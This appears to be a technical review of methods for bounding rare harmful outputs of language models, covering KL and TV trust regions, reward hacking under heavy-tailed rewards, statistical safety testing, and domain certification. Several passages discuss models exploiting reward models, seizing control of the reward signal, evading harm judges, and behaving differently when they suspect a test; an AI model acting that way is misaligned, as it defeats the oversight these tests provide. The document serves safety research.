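Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive tighter versions in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives their results for outputs of 4,096 tokens. The largest per-token KL is 0.0001 nats and the largest per-token TV is 0.005. For whole outputs, the KL is 0.01 nats and the TV is 0.05.

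| Limit on the difference between prefixes | Growth with length | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-token TV | T² | 839 |
| The same sum, capped at 1 | T | 79.9 |
| Pinsker's inequality on the total KL so far | T^1.5 | 24.7 |
| TV between whole outputs | T | 4.1 |

If only the KL figures are known, the first bound is 1,677 and the last is 8.2. The last row uses the fact that two policies' prefixes differ no more than their whole outputs do.

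A bound of 4.1 is still too large to use, although Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long outputs. The average reward can change by at most 0.05, since the whole-output TV is 0.05 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the estimate would have to exceed 4.1 to prove any improvement. Reducing the classical bound to 0.01 at this length would require a per-token TV of at most 0.000017.

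Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of training, controls the distance between the new and old policies by clipping. For each sampled token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and the training objective gains nothing from moving this ratio beyond a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The next-token TV between the policies is half the average of |ratio − 1| over all tokens drawn from the old policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO constrains an estimate of this average based on a single token.

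One token's probability ratio can be a poor measure of how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.75 gives a ratio of 0.83, which passes the clipping check although the TV is at least 0.15. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 gives a ratio of 2, which fails although the TV may be only 0.001. Clipping does not strictly limit the ratio either, according to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), which proposes a smooth penalty based on divergence instead. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a step that moves each next-token distribution back within a KL limit.

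Li and colleagues also consider differences in token probabilities that exist before any update. Developers often use one program to generate outputs and another to train the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding error can change which subnetworks are used and shift a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

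Trust Region Masking computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at every position of every sampled output. If any value exceeds a threshold δ, the method excludes the entire output from the update. Excluding only the tokens at those positions would not restore the guarantee, because the two policies would remain just as far apart.

Masking whole outputs doesn't restore the guarantee either, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The error bound requires the KL to be at most δ after every prefix the old policy could generate, including those that appear in no sample. If the mask removes even one output, this condition is false and the bound does not apply. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the share of accepted outputs above 70% as a diagnostic, but at 70% the condition has clearly failed. Even if the mask accepts all 1,000 sampled outputs, up to 0.3% of the policy's outputs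 could still violate the limit, at 95% confidence.

The paper also gives a guarantee that does not need the condition. It subtracts three terms from the estimated improvement: the rejected share, the whole-output TV, and an error bound for the accepted outputs. If 30% of outputs are rejected, the estimate must exceed 0.30 plus the other two terms to guarantee any improvement.

Masking helped in practice when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, using one program to generate text and another to train the model. PPO clipping made training less stable. With masking, training stayed stable and scores on a competition test kept improving when the limit was either 0.05 nats on the largest per-token KL or 0.001 on the average. Training failed with either limit doubled and used alone, but worked with both doubled limits together.

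The theory doesn't explain this success. A threshold of 0.05 nats is 500 times looser than the value in the table, and for 4,096 tokens it guarantees only that the error is below about 2,600. Masking probably helps by removing a few outputs that would otherwise cause large, mistaken updates. Masking also rejects long outputs more often, because they have more tokens that could exceed the limit. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length.

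A trust region limits one update at a time. The triangle inequality bounds the total change only by the sum of the steps, so a thousand updates that each move the policy by a TV of 0.001 can take it to a TV of 1 from where it started. A developer who wants the final model to stay near a trusted reference has to limit that distance separately.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The penalty on KL from the reference model is meant to provide this protection, but its effect depends on how rewards are distributed under that model. Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as an output's true value plus an error, and ask whether a small KL ensures that a policy with a high measured reward also has high true value.

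A bound does not protect if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any number M and any positive ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. They construct this policy by choosing a high reward threshold and increasing the probability of every output above it by the same factor.

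For example, suppose the reward under the reference exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t of at least 1. The average reward is then 2. Rewards above one million have a total probability of 10⁻¹², and their average is two million. If a policy raises their total probability to 0.001 and scales everything else down slightly, its KL from the reference is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

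The average reward rises by about 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000. A higher threshold raises the average more with less KL. Raising the total probability of rewards above one billion to 0.00001 requires a KL of only 0.0003 nats and increases the average by about 20,000. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy with a KL of 0.02 nats could raise the average by more than 0.2.

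The TV in the first case is 0.001, so the event guarantee still holds, and no kind of output becomes more than 0.1 percentage points more likely. But the rise of 2,000 in average reward is not evidence of better quality. The policy answers as the reference would in 99.9% of cases, and the rise comes from the remaining outputs, which have extreme scores. If those scores come from errors, the true value is no higher than before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

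With light tails, a limit on KL limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the true value also has no upper limit and is independent of the error, relaxing the penalty raises it without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a normal distribution, but the reward model makes errors only on outputs of middling value. The errors are light-tailed and have mean zero at every level of true value. Even so, as the score required for selection rises, the true value of the selected outputs approaches the average, because the highest scores come from large positive errors on middling outputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence between error and true value explains earlier experiments in which true quality fell once the KL grew too large.

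Their tests suggest that real reward models have light tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with a larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. Both sets of scores were roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for sequences with unusually high scores found none that a policy could exploit with little KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

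However, the tests covered only two models, and the search could reach only a small part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A sample of 30,000 is also too small to detect outcomes with probability 10⁻¹², and the policy in the example gets its reward from such outcomes. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent could then receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

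### Penalising Rényi divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose changing the penalty instead. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the maximum density ratio. Higher orders give more weight to outputs that the policy makes far more likely than the reference does. The policy that moves probability 0.001 to rewards above one million has a KL of 0.02 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8 nats.

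The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. Under KL, an output's probability is multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, which can grow faster than any heavy tail decays. Under a Rényi limit, outputs with rewards below a threshold get no probability. Above the threshold, the multiplier is proportional to (reward − threshold)^(1/(α−1)), which grows only linearly when α = 2.

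Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite when the probability that the reward exceeds t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ), for some positive K and θ. When θ is below 1, the tail can be heavy enough that a limit on KL divergence does not keep the average finite. Their bound on the increase in reward contains constants that remain even when the divergence is zero, so it does not imply that a very small divergence allows only a very small increase.

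The theorem does not cover the 1/t² example, whose tail is heavier than any of these. Order 2 is not quite enough there because the average squared reward is infinite, so a policy can raise the average reward without limit by spreading small changes over many reward levels. Higher orders are enough. With order 3 and a limit of 0.02 nats, the average reward stays below 2.56 by Hölder's inequality, compared with 2 under the reference.

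Best-of-N sampling offers a similar protection because it never makes an output more than N times as likely as it is under the reference. In the 1/t² example, keeping the best of 100 answers gives an average reward of about 18. Zhang and colleagues prove a general limit for this method under their own tail assumption.

The experiments used a small reward model for training and a stronger one to score the results. They created heavy tails by raising the training rewards to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of answers but exaggerates extreme scores. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and then mostly levelled off. The pattern was similar when the policy learned to exploit a reward model with token strings that can decode to nonsense.

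Part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better one, because all the runs used the same coefficient, β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The judge was another reward model, so these results don't show how people would rate the answers.

### When the reference is an imitation

A penalty on distance from the reference protects people only if the reference is trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues consider a reference that has learned to imitate a trusted policy, as a language model learns to imitate human writers.

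Suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action, and the imitation takes it with probability 0.001. The imitation has learned well, since the trusted policy's KL from it is only 0.001 nats. A new policy that always takes the action has a KL of ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, from the imitation, but an infinite KL from the trusted policy.

Training an imitation keeps KL(trusted‖imitation) small, and the penalty in reinforcement learning keeps KL(policy‖imitation) small. Together they still don't limit KL(policy‖trusted), because KL is asymmetric and has no triangle inequality.

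TV satisfies the triangle inequality. If the imitation is 0.001 from the trusted people's policy, as in this example, and a developer keeps the new policy within 0.01 of the imitation, then the new policy is within 0.011 of the trusted people's policy. But reward training would still use the whole 0.01 to shift probability to the actions with the highest expected reward, and in unfamiliar situations nobody can check that the imitation is within 0.001 of the trusted people's policy.

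The example shows that a policy can have a small KL divergence from the imitation and still behave in ways the trusted people never would. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal imitator, such a policy with nearly the maximum reward always exists. Their imitator considers every computable theory of how the trusted people behave. Each theory's starting weight halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it, and the imitator updates these weights as it observes more behaviour.

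For any theory, there is an alternative that makes the same predictions until some event occurs for the first time and then predicts that the people will pursue maximum reward. Both theories predict the data before the event equally well, so the alternative's weight relative to the original does not change. If the alternative takes 100 more bits to write, that relative weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. After the event, a policy that pursues near-maximum reward therefore has a KL of at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats, from the imitation. This limit applies to the total KL, however long the policy continues.

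The penalty does not depend on how safely the trusted people behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem's assumptions may not hold for real systems. It concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run and that language models only roughly resemble. The reward must also be simple to describe, and training must be able to find the policy. The result is worrying only if near-maximum reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to obtain it is to take control of the reward signal.

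Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The experiment limited the teacher's total KL to either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript.

With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL came from the first few empty turns, because once a transcript contains several, more of them become likely under the original model too. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but could not fully maintain it. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat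 teacher 85% of the time.

With a KL of 10 nats, a trained policy can always do something that the reference does only once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the trained policy is probably further from human behaviour than from the reference that imitates it. When they lengthened the transcripts but kept the total KL the same, the KL per token fell, yet silences stayed as frequent or became more frequent. Developers should therefore track the total KL over an output rather than the average per token.

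The experiment involved only a few runs, and the behaviour was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The experiment shows that reward training can find a simple behaviour to which the imitation assigns a small, nonzero probability, but it did not test the claim that policies with near-maximum reward are simple to describe.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious reference, the imitator from the earlier work on asking for help. If the imitator's set of plausible theories includes the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the people, so any limit on the first also limits the second. In the example, the imitator would give the forbidden action zero probability, so a policy with finite KL from the imitator could never take it.

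The agent would still sometimes have to ask a person. Nobody yet has a practical version for large models. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every important theory.

### When closeness is the training goal

In all these cases, the reward pulls the policy away from its reference. A developer can remove this conflict by making closeness to a safe system the goal of training. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) does this for phones, which often lack the memory for two models.

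The target is a language model combined with a guard model. The guard checks each answer and replaces any it classifies as unsafe with a fixed refusal. The language model is trained to behave like this pair on its own. Its weights do not change, and training adjusts only a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 learned vectors placed before the user's prompt.

Alfarra and colleagues justify a TV objective with the bounded-score guarantee, which limits how far the new model's average safety score can be from the target's. They cannot compute the TV directly, so they derive an upper bound from individual sampled answers. This bound is as loose as the earlier one from single observed tokens.

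The method then replaces this bound with a loss based on log-probabilities, which is easier to optimise. For each sampled answer, the loss has two terms. One rewards the model for giving probability to the answer, weighted by the guard's probability that the answer is safe. The other rewards it for giving probability to the refusal, weighted by the guard's probability that the answer is unsafe. Each term stops counting once the model's probability reaches the corresponding weight. Without these caps, the expected loss would equal the KL of the target from the model plus a constant. The method is therefore closer to KL training than its name suggests, and a low loss does not guarantee a low TV.

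Both TV and KL training made the models safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests unlike the training prompts, the TV version improved the safety scores of two of the four models by about 20%. It needed about 10% more computation than the language model alone and less than 1% more memory. The two versions had similar safety scores but differed greatly on 2,000 safe prompts:

| System | Safe prompts refused |
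|---|---|
| Language model alone | 27.3% |
| Language model with guard (the target) | 35.9% |
| Soft prompt trained with TV loss | 36.1% |
| Soft prompt trained with KL loss | 84.6% |

The KL version refuses 48.7 percentage points more often than the target, so its average TV from the target on these prompts is at least 0.43, with 95% confidence. By Pinsker's inequality, its average KL is at least 0.37 nats, so training on KL did not make the KL small here. The caps may explain why the TV version did better, since they stop training from raising the probability of a refusal once it matches the guard's estimate of the risk.

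Alfarra and colleagues also tried PPO, with the guard's safety score as the reward and a KL penalty towards the original model. Training made progress only when the penalty was close to zero, so almost nothing kept the policy near the original model. PPO raised the larger Llama model's safety score from 46% to 72%, but it did not consistently outperform a simpler reward-based method.

The TV version refuses at almost the same rate as the target, but this does not give an upper bound on the distance between them, because they could refuse different prompts or give different answers. Alfarra and colleagues did not estimate the TV distance. An auditor could estimate it by sampling, because the target's probability of returning any answer other than the refusal is the language model's probability of that answer multiplied by the probability the guard assigns to that answer being safe.

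## What evidence can bound the probability of rare, severe failures?

A developer worried about one kind of failure can test for it directly, without measuring the model's distance from any target. If a human or automated judge can decide whether any given output is harmful, the only unknown is p, the probability that the judge labels an output harmful. The developer can estimate p from the judge's labels on sampled outputs, without log-probabilities, and longer outputs don't require more trials.

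### No failures in N trials

If each trial fails with probability p, then N independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 0.05 when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N.

If N trials produce no failures, 3/N is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p, because a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time if p were higher. Three hundred clean trials give a bound of 0.01, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a TV distance to within one in a million takes about 1.8 trillion outputs.

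A model that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, three million trials have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. For that chance to be 95%, the rate has to be below about one in 58 million. If the developer finds a failure and retrains the model to remove it, the result is a new model, and its count of failure-free trials starts again from zero.

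The number of samples needed grows slowly with the number of kinds of harm. To bound 1,000 named kinds at once with 95% confidence, the developer allows each a 0.005% risk of error. The ln(20) in the formula then becomes ln(20,000), which is 3.3 times as large. TV, however, covers all 2ᴹ subsets of the M possible outputs, so the logarithm becomes proportional to M, and M is more than 10⁵⁰⁰ for answers of a hundred tokens. Unlike a TV bound, the bound on named kinds doesn't cover harms that nobody has named or that the judge can't recognise.

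### Exact intervals and a search for harmful answers

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the zero-failure rule to any number of failures. After x failures in n trials, its upper end is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have probability α/2, and its lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would have that probability. With α = 0.05, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, however small that rate is. For example, ten failures in 10,000 trials give an interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018.

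Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the interval to a model's answers to one fixed prompt. With no failures, the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. It is higher than 3/n because the interval divides the 5% risk of error between its two ends. A developer who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side:

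| Failures in three million trials | 95% upper confidence bound (per million) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.7 |

A few failures therefore loosen the bound without destroying it, provided the developer chose the number of trials in advance.

Nazeri and colleagues were mainly interested in the lower end of the interval, which is zero whenever the sample contains no failures. They tested three small open models on prompts that asked for dangerous or illegal help, with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. This allowed only about 11 to 95 answers per setting, and none were harmful. The intervals therefore all started at zero, and their upper ends ranged from 0.038 to 0.284.

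Their alternative treats all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. They assume that once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation is harmful too. So when the search reaches a harmful partial answer, it adds that answer's whole probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. No complete answer is counted twice, so the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm that holds with certainty, not just at some confidence level.

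To help the search find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal activations separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers, and use the difference between the two averages as a "harmful" direction. The search always expands the partial answer that scores best on a combination of its probability and how strongly its activations point in this direction. A poor direction makes the search less productive, but the bound stays valid.

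For one prompt to a Llama model with three billion parameters, the search proved a harm probability of at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, while sampling gave an upper end of 0.052. The true value could lie anywhere between these figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. In another experiment, the search found an odd token that was always among the ten most likely but had such a low probability that ordinary sampling would almost never have found it. Whenever the model wrote this token, a harmful answer followed.

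A lower bound can refute a safety claim but cannot support one. The 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ figure also depends on the judge, which here was a list of three forbidden terms, so an answer that mentioned one of them while refusing to help would count as harmful.

*Beaver* (2026) presents a verifier that systematically explores a model's possible outputs and keeps provably correct bounds at every step. An upper bound on the probability of harm has to count every unexplored output as harmful. This can work for short outputs with a few likely forms, but it is impractical for long text. A typical answer of 1,000 tokens can have a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, so exploring billions of harmless answers would barely lower the bound from 1.

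### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests collect one answer per prompt, often by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, checked how much this misses. They put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models, without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 randomly sampled answers, and scored them all with an automated judge.

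| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe with more than about 1,000.

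The zero-failure rule makes the result less surprising. One clean random answer to a request gives an upper confidence bound of 0.95 on that request's failure probability, and 10,000 clean random answers lower the bound to 0.0003. The rule doesn't apply to a greedy answer, because it isn't a random draw.

The right-hand column is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at least on Olmo's answers, but they could still account for some of the increase for the other models.

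### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the alteration. If Q is the model under test, R is the altered model, and h(x) is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for others, then

Q(harm) = Σ R(x) × (Q(x)/R(x)) × h(x).

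The tester therefore samples from R, weights each harmful answer x by Q(x)/R(x), counts each harmless answer as zero, and averages the results. For example, suppose Q's answers are harmful with probability 0.0001 and R's with probability 0.5, and R produces the various harmful answers in the same proportions as Q. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002. A sample of 500 answers from R contains about 250 harmful ones, so the average is about 0.0001, with a typical relative error of 4.5%. A sample of 500 from Q would probably contain no harmful answers.

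Angell and colleagues build R by steering the original model, which means adding a "harmful" direction to its activations as it writes. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's harmful answers less, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes noisier. Switching back to the original model after a certain number of tokens, or mixing the steered and original models' next-token distributions, keeps R closer to Q. The researchers choose the settings with a pilot on a tenth of the requests.

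With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, importance sampling generally gave estimates that matched those from 10,000 direct samples. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare. However, the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. Estimates below about 0.0001 are therefore largely unchecked, even though importance sampling would be most useful in that range.

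The estimator is unbiased, but a single estimate can miss an entire type of failure. Suppose the model gives harmful answers of type A with probability 0.00001 and of type B with probability 0.001, and steering raises type A to 0.5 but lowers type B to 0.000001. In about 999 of every 1,000 runs with 1,000 samples each, no type B answer appears, and the estimate is about 0.00001, a hundred times too low. In the remaining run, one type B answer appears with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate is about 1. The average over all runs is correct, but a tester who does one run will almost always get the low estimate and can't tell from the samples that it is wrong.

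An importance-sampling estimate is therefore not an upper bound. Limiting the weights would help. If a coin flip decides whether each whole answer comes from the original model or the steered one, no weight can exceed 2. Type B answers then appear at no less than half their normal rate, and the zero-failure rule gives a valid bound of 6/N. That is twice the bound from N direct samples, so steering does not reduce the number of samples needed for failures it does not make more likely. Angell and colleagues mix the models token by token, which limits the weights much less tightly. With equal mixing over 20 steered tokens, a weight can still reach about a million.

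The estimated probability of harm can also depend heavily on how a request is worded. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to break the models' safety training. For one request, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst rewrite. Testing the original wording three million times would have given almost no warning of the risk from that rewrite.

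One response is to treat the prompt as random too. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a harm probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewritten requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. Both sets were rewrites of the same requests, so the test did not show whether the predictions would hold for a new kind of user.

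### Models that return only text

Importance sampling with a steered model requires the weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare-event probabilities from a model's text alone, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their method, RARETRAP, reaches a rare event through a series of less extreme ones:

1. Draw random prompts and score the severity of each answer, for example by its length.
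2. Keep the prompts with the most severe answers, such as the top tenth.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts to generate new ones, accepting only changes that keep the severity above the same threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until enough answers reach the target severity.

The estimate is the product of the shares of prompts that pass each stage. If three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts and 40% of the final prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4 = 0.0004. Direct sampling would take about 2,500 prompts, on average, to produce one such case.

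Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for excessively long and repetitive answers, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length only. Every model showed the behaviour it was tested for, but the probabilities varied greatly. These failures waste computing power, and the experiments did not measure dangerous content.

The method also depends on a score that rises gradually as prompts get closer to causing the failure. For example, prompts that produce 2,000-token answers may help the search find prompts that produce 10,000-token answers. A backdoor triggered by one exact phrase provides no such guidance, because every prompt without the phrase scores zero.

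The program generates each random prompt by drawing a point from a normal distribution and converting it into tokens through another language model's internal representation of its vocabulary. The resulting text may not resemble anything a user would write, so Eshra and colleagues present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the failures occur in real use.

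*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of a catastrophic answer over a distribution of whole conversations. According to NWQuantum's summary of the same title, the method draws series of related questions from a graph, a ChatGPT-based judge labels the answers, and the bounds come from Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals. The method catches failures that develop over several turns, but its bounds apply only to conversations drawn in that way.

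Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many answers a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They use survival analysis, a set of methods for studying waiting times, because even the largest practical number of samples may not include an unsafe answer.

### Limiting each output for any prompt

All of these tests rely on prompts that someone has chosen or drawn at random, and an attacker can choose others. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose guarantee holds for every prompt. The system suits a chatbot with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions.

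The system, VALID, combines a capable general model, L, with a small guide model, G, trained only on text from the permitted domain. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x. If y has N tokens, VALID accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

The developer sets k, and a smaller k is stricter. After T rejected answers, the system abstains. Each attempt can return y only if L's probability for y is within this limit, so over T attempts the combined system M satisfies

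M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt. An attacker may be able to make L output almost anything, but G does not take the prompt as input, so the probability it assigns to a plan to commit tax fraud stays tiny. A secret trigger phrase in L does not weaken the guarantee either.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. In each case, they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. The bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic texts. In the medical system, keeping the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic text in the test set meant rejecting 15% of on-topic answers.

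The cost also appears in a benchmark of medical research questions, where a question counts as correct only if L chooses the right answer and VALID accepts the corresponding full answer:

| Limit on each off-topic test answer | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The guarantee is multiplicative, like the copyright protection of Vyas and colleagues that inspired it. The value of k that best separated on-topic from off-topic medical texts, 5.35, allows a factor of about 41 per token over the guide's probability. If the guide gives a 50-token off-topic answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, VALID with one attempt returns that answer with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. If the developer knew only that the system was within a TV of 0.01 of the guide, the answer's probability could be as high as 0.01.

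But VALID limits the probability of each answer separately, and an attacker usually doesn't care about the exact wording. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate an off-topic response about once a year. That is low enough for one particular answer, but if 1,000 different forbidden answers each had that probability, the service could return one of them about 300 times a year.

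Adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers of 50 tokens gives 2^(50k) times the guide's total probability for them. With k = 5.35, that factor is about 10⁸⁰, so the total bound is vacuous unless the guide's probability of producing any of these answers is below about 10⁻⁸⁰. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the total over the forbidden set, so they report the largest bound among the off-topic texts in their test set. Forbidden texts outside the test set may have larger bounds.

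VALID also can't distinguish good advice from bad within its domain. The guide models are small, and Emde and colleagues doubt that they can tell apart similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical chatbot could pass the check and still recommend a fatal dose. Because the guide doesn't receive the question, VALID might also let a tax chatbot answer "Once a year" to a user who asked how often to shower.

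### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Result | Access | Judge of harm | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule and Clopper–Pearson | Upper confidence bound | Text | Must not miss harmful outputs | One prompt, or random draws from a stated distribution |
| Tree search | Certain lower bound | Weights | Must not flag harmless outputs, and harm must be irreversible | One prompt |
| Importance sampling | Estimate | Weights | Must be right about both kinds of output | One prompt at a time |
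| RARETRAP | Estimate | Text | Must give a graded score | Artificial random prompts |
| Domain certification | Certain upper bound for each output | Log-probabilities of both models | None while running, but someone must define what is forbidden | Any prompt |

If a judge is known to miss 20% of harmful outputs, an upper bound of one in a million on the probability of a flagged output becomes 1.25 in a million for a harmful one. But the miss rate is hard to know, because a judge that catches most insults may miss nearly every subtle flaw in a program. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could write harmful outputs that evade detection. If the judge also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs, a test with three million trials produces about 300 false alarms, and unless people review them, the upper bound can't fall much below 0.0001.

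All of the methods also assume that the model stays fixed. A fine-tuned successor needs new tests, and the same weights may also need them at another temperature or in different software. The proof for domain certification, however, holds for any general model L, so the developer can replace L and keep the guarantee as long as the guide and the acceptance rule stay the same.

### When the model suspects a test

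A statistical bound from test prompts applies to deployment only if the model behaves the same way in testing and deployment. It might not if the prompts differ, though the factor r from the discussion of average prompts can sometimes correct for this. The problem is harder if the model detects tests and changes its behaviour, because its failure rate then depends on whether it is being tested.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes its tests of new models before release. In 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the figure does not show that the results were wrong.

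The zero-failure rule could give a much weaker bound if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of test episodes but never when handling users' requests. Only 4% of the trials then carry information about deployment, so three million clean trials count as 120,000, and the bound rises from one in a million to 25 in a million. This higher bound still assumes that the episodes in which the model suspects nothing resemble real use. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean trials would bound its failure rate in deployment.

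The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in similar production situations. All six did worse in the tests, so test results are not always too optimistic. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if it was wrong.

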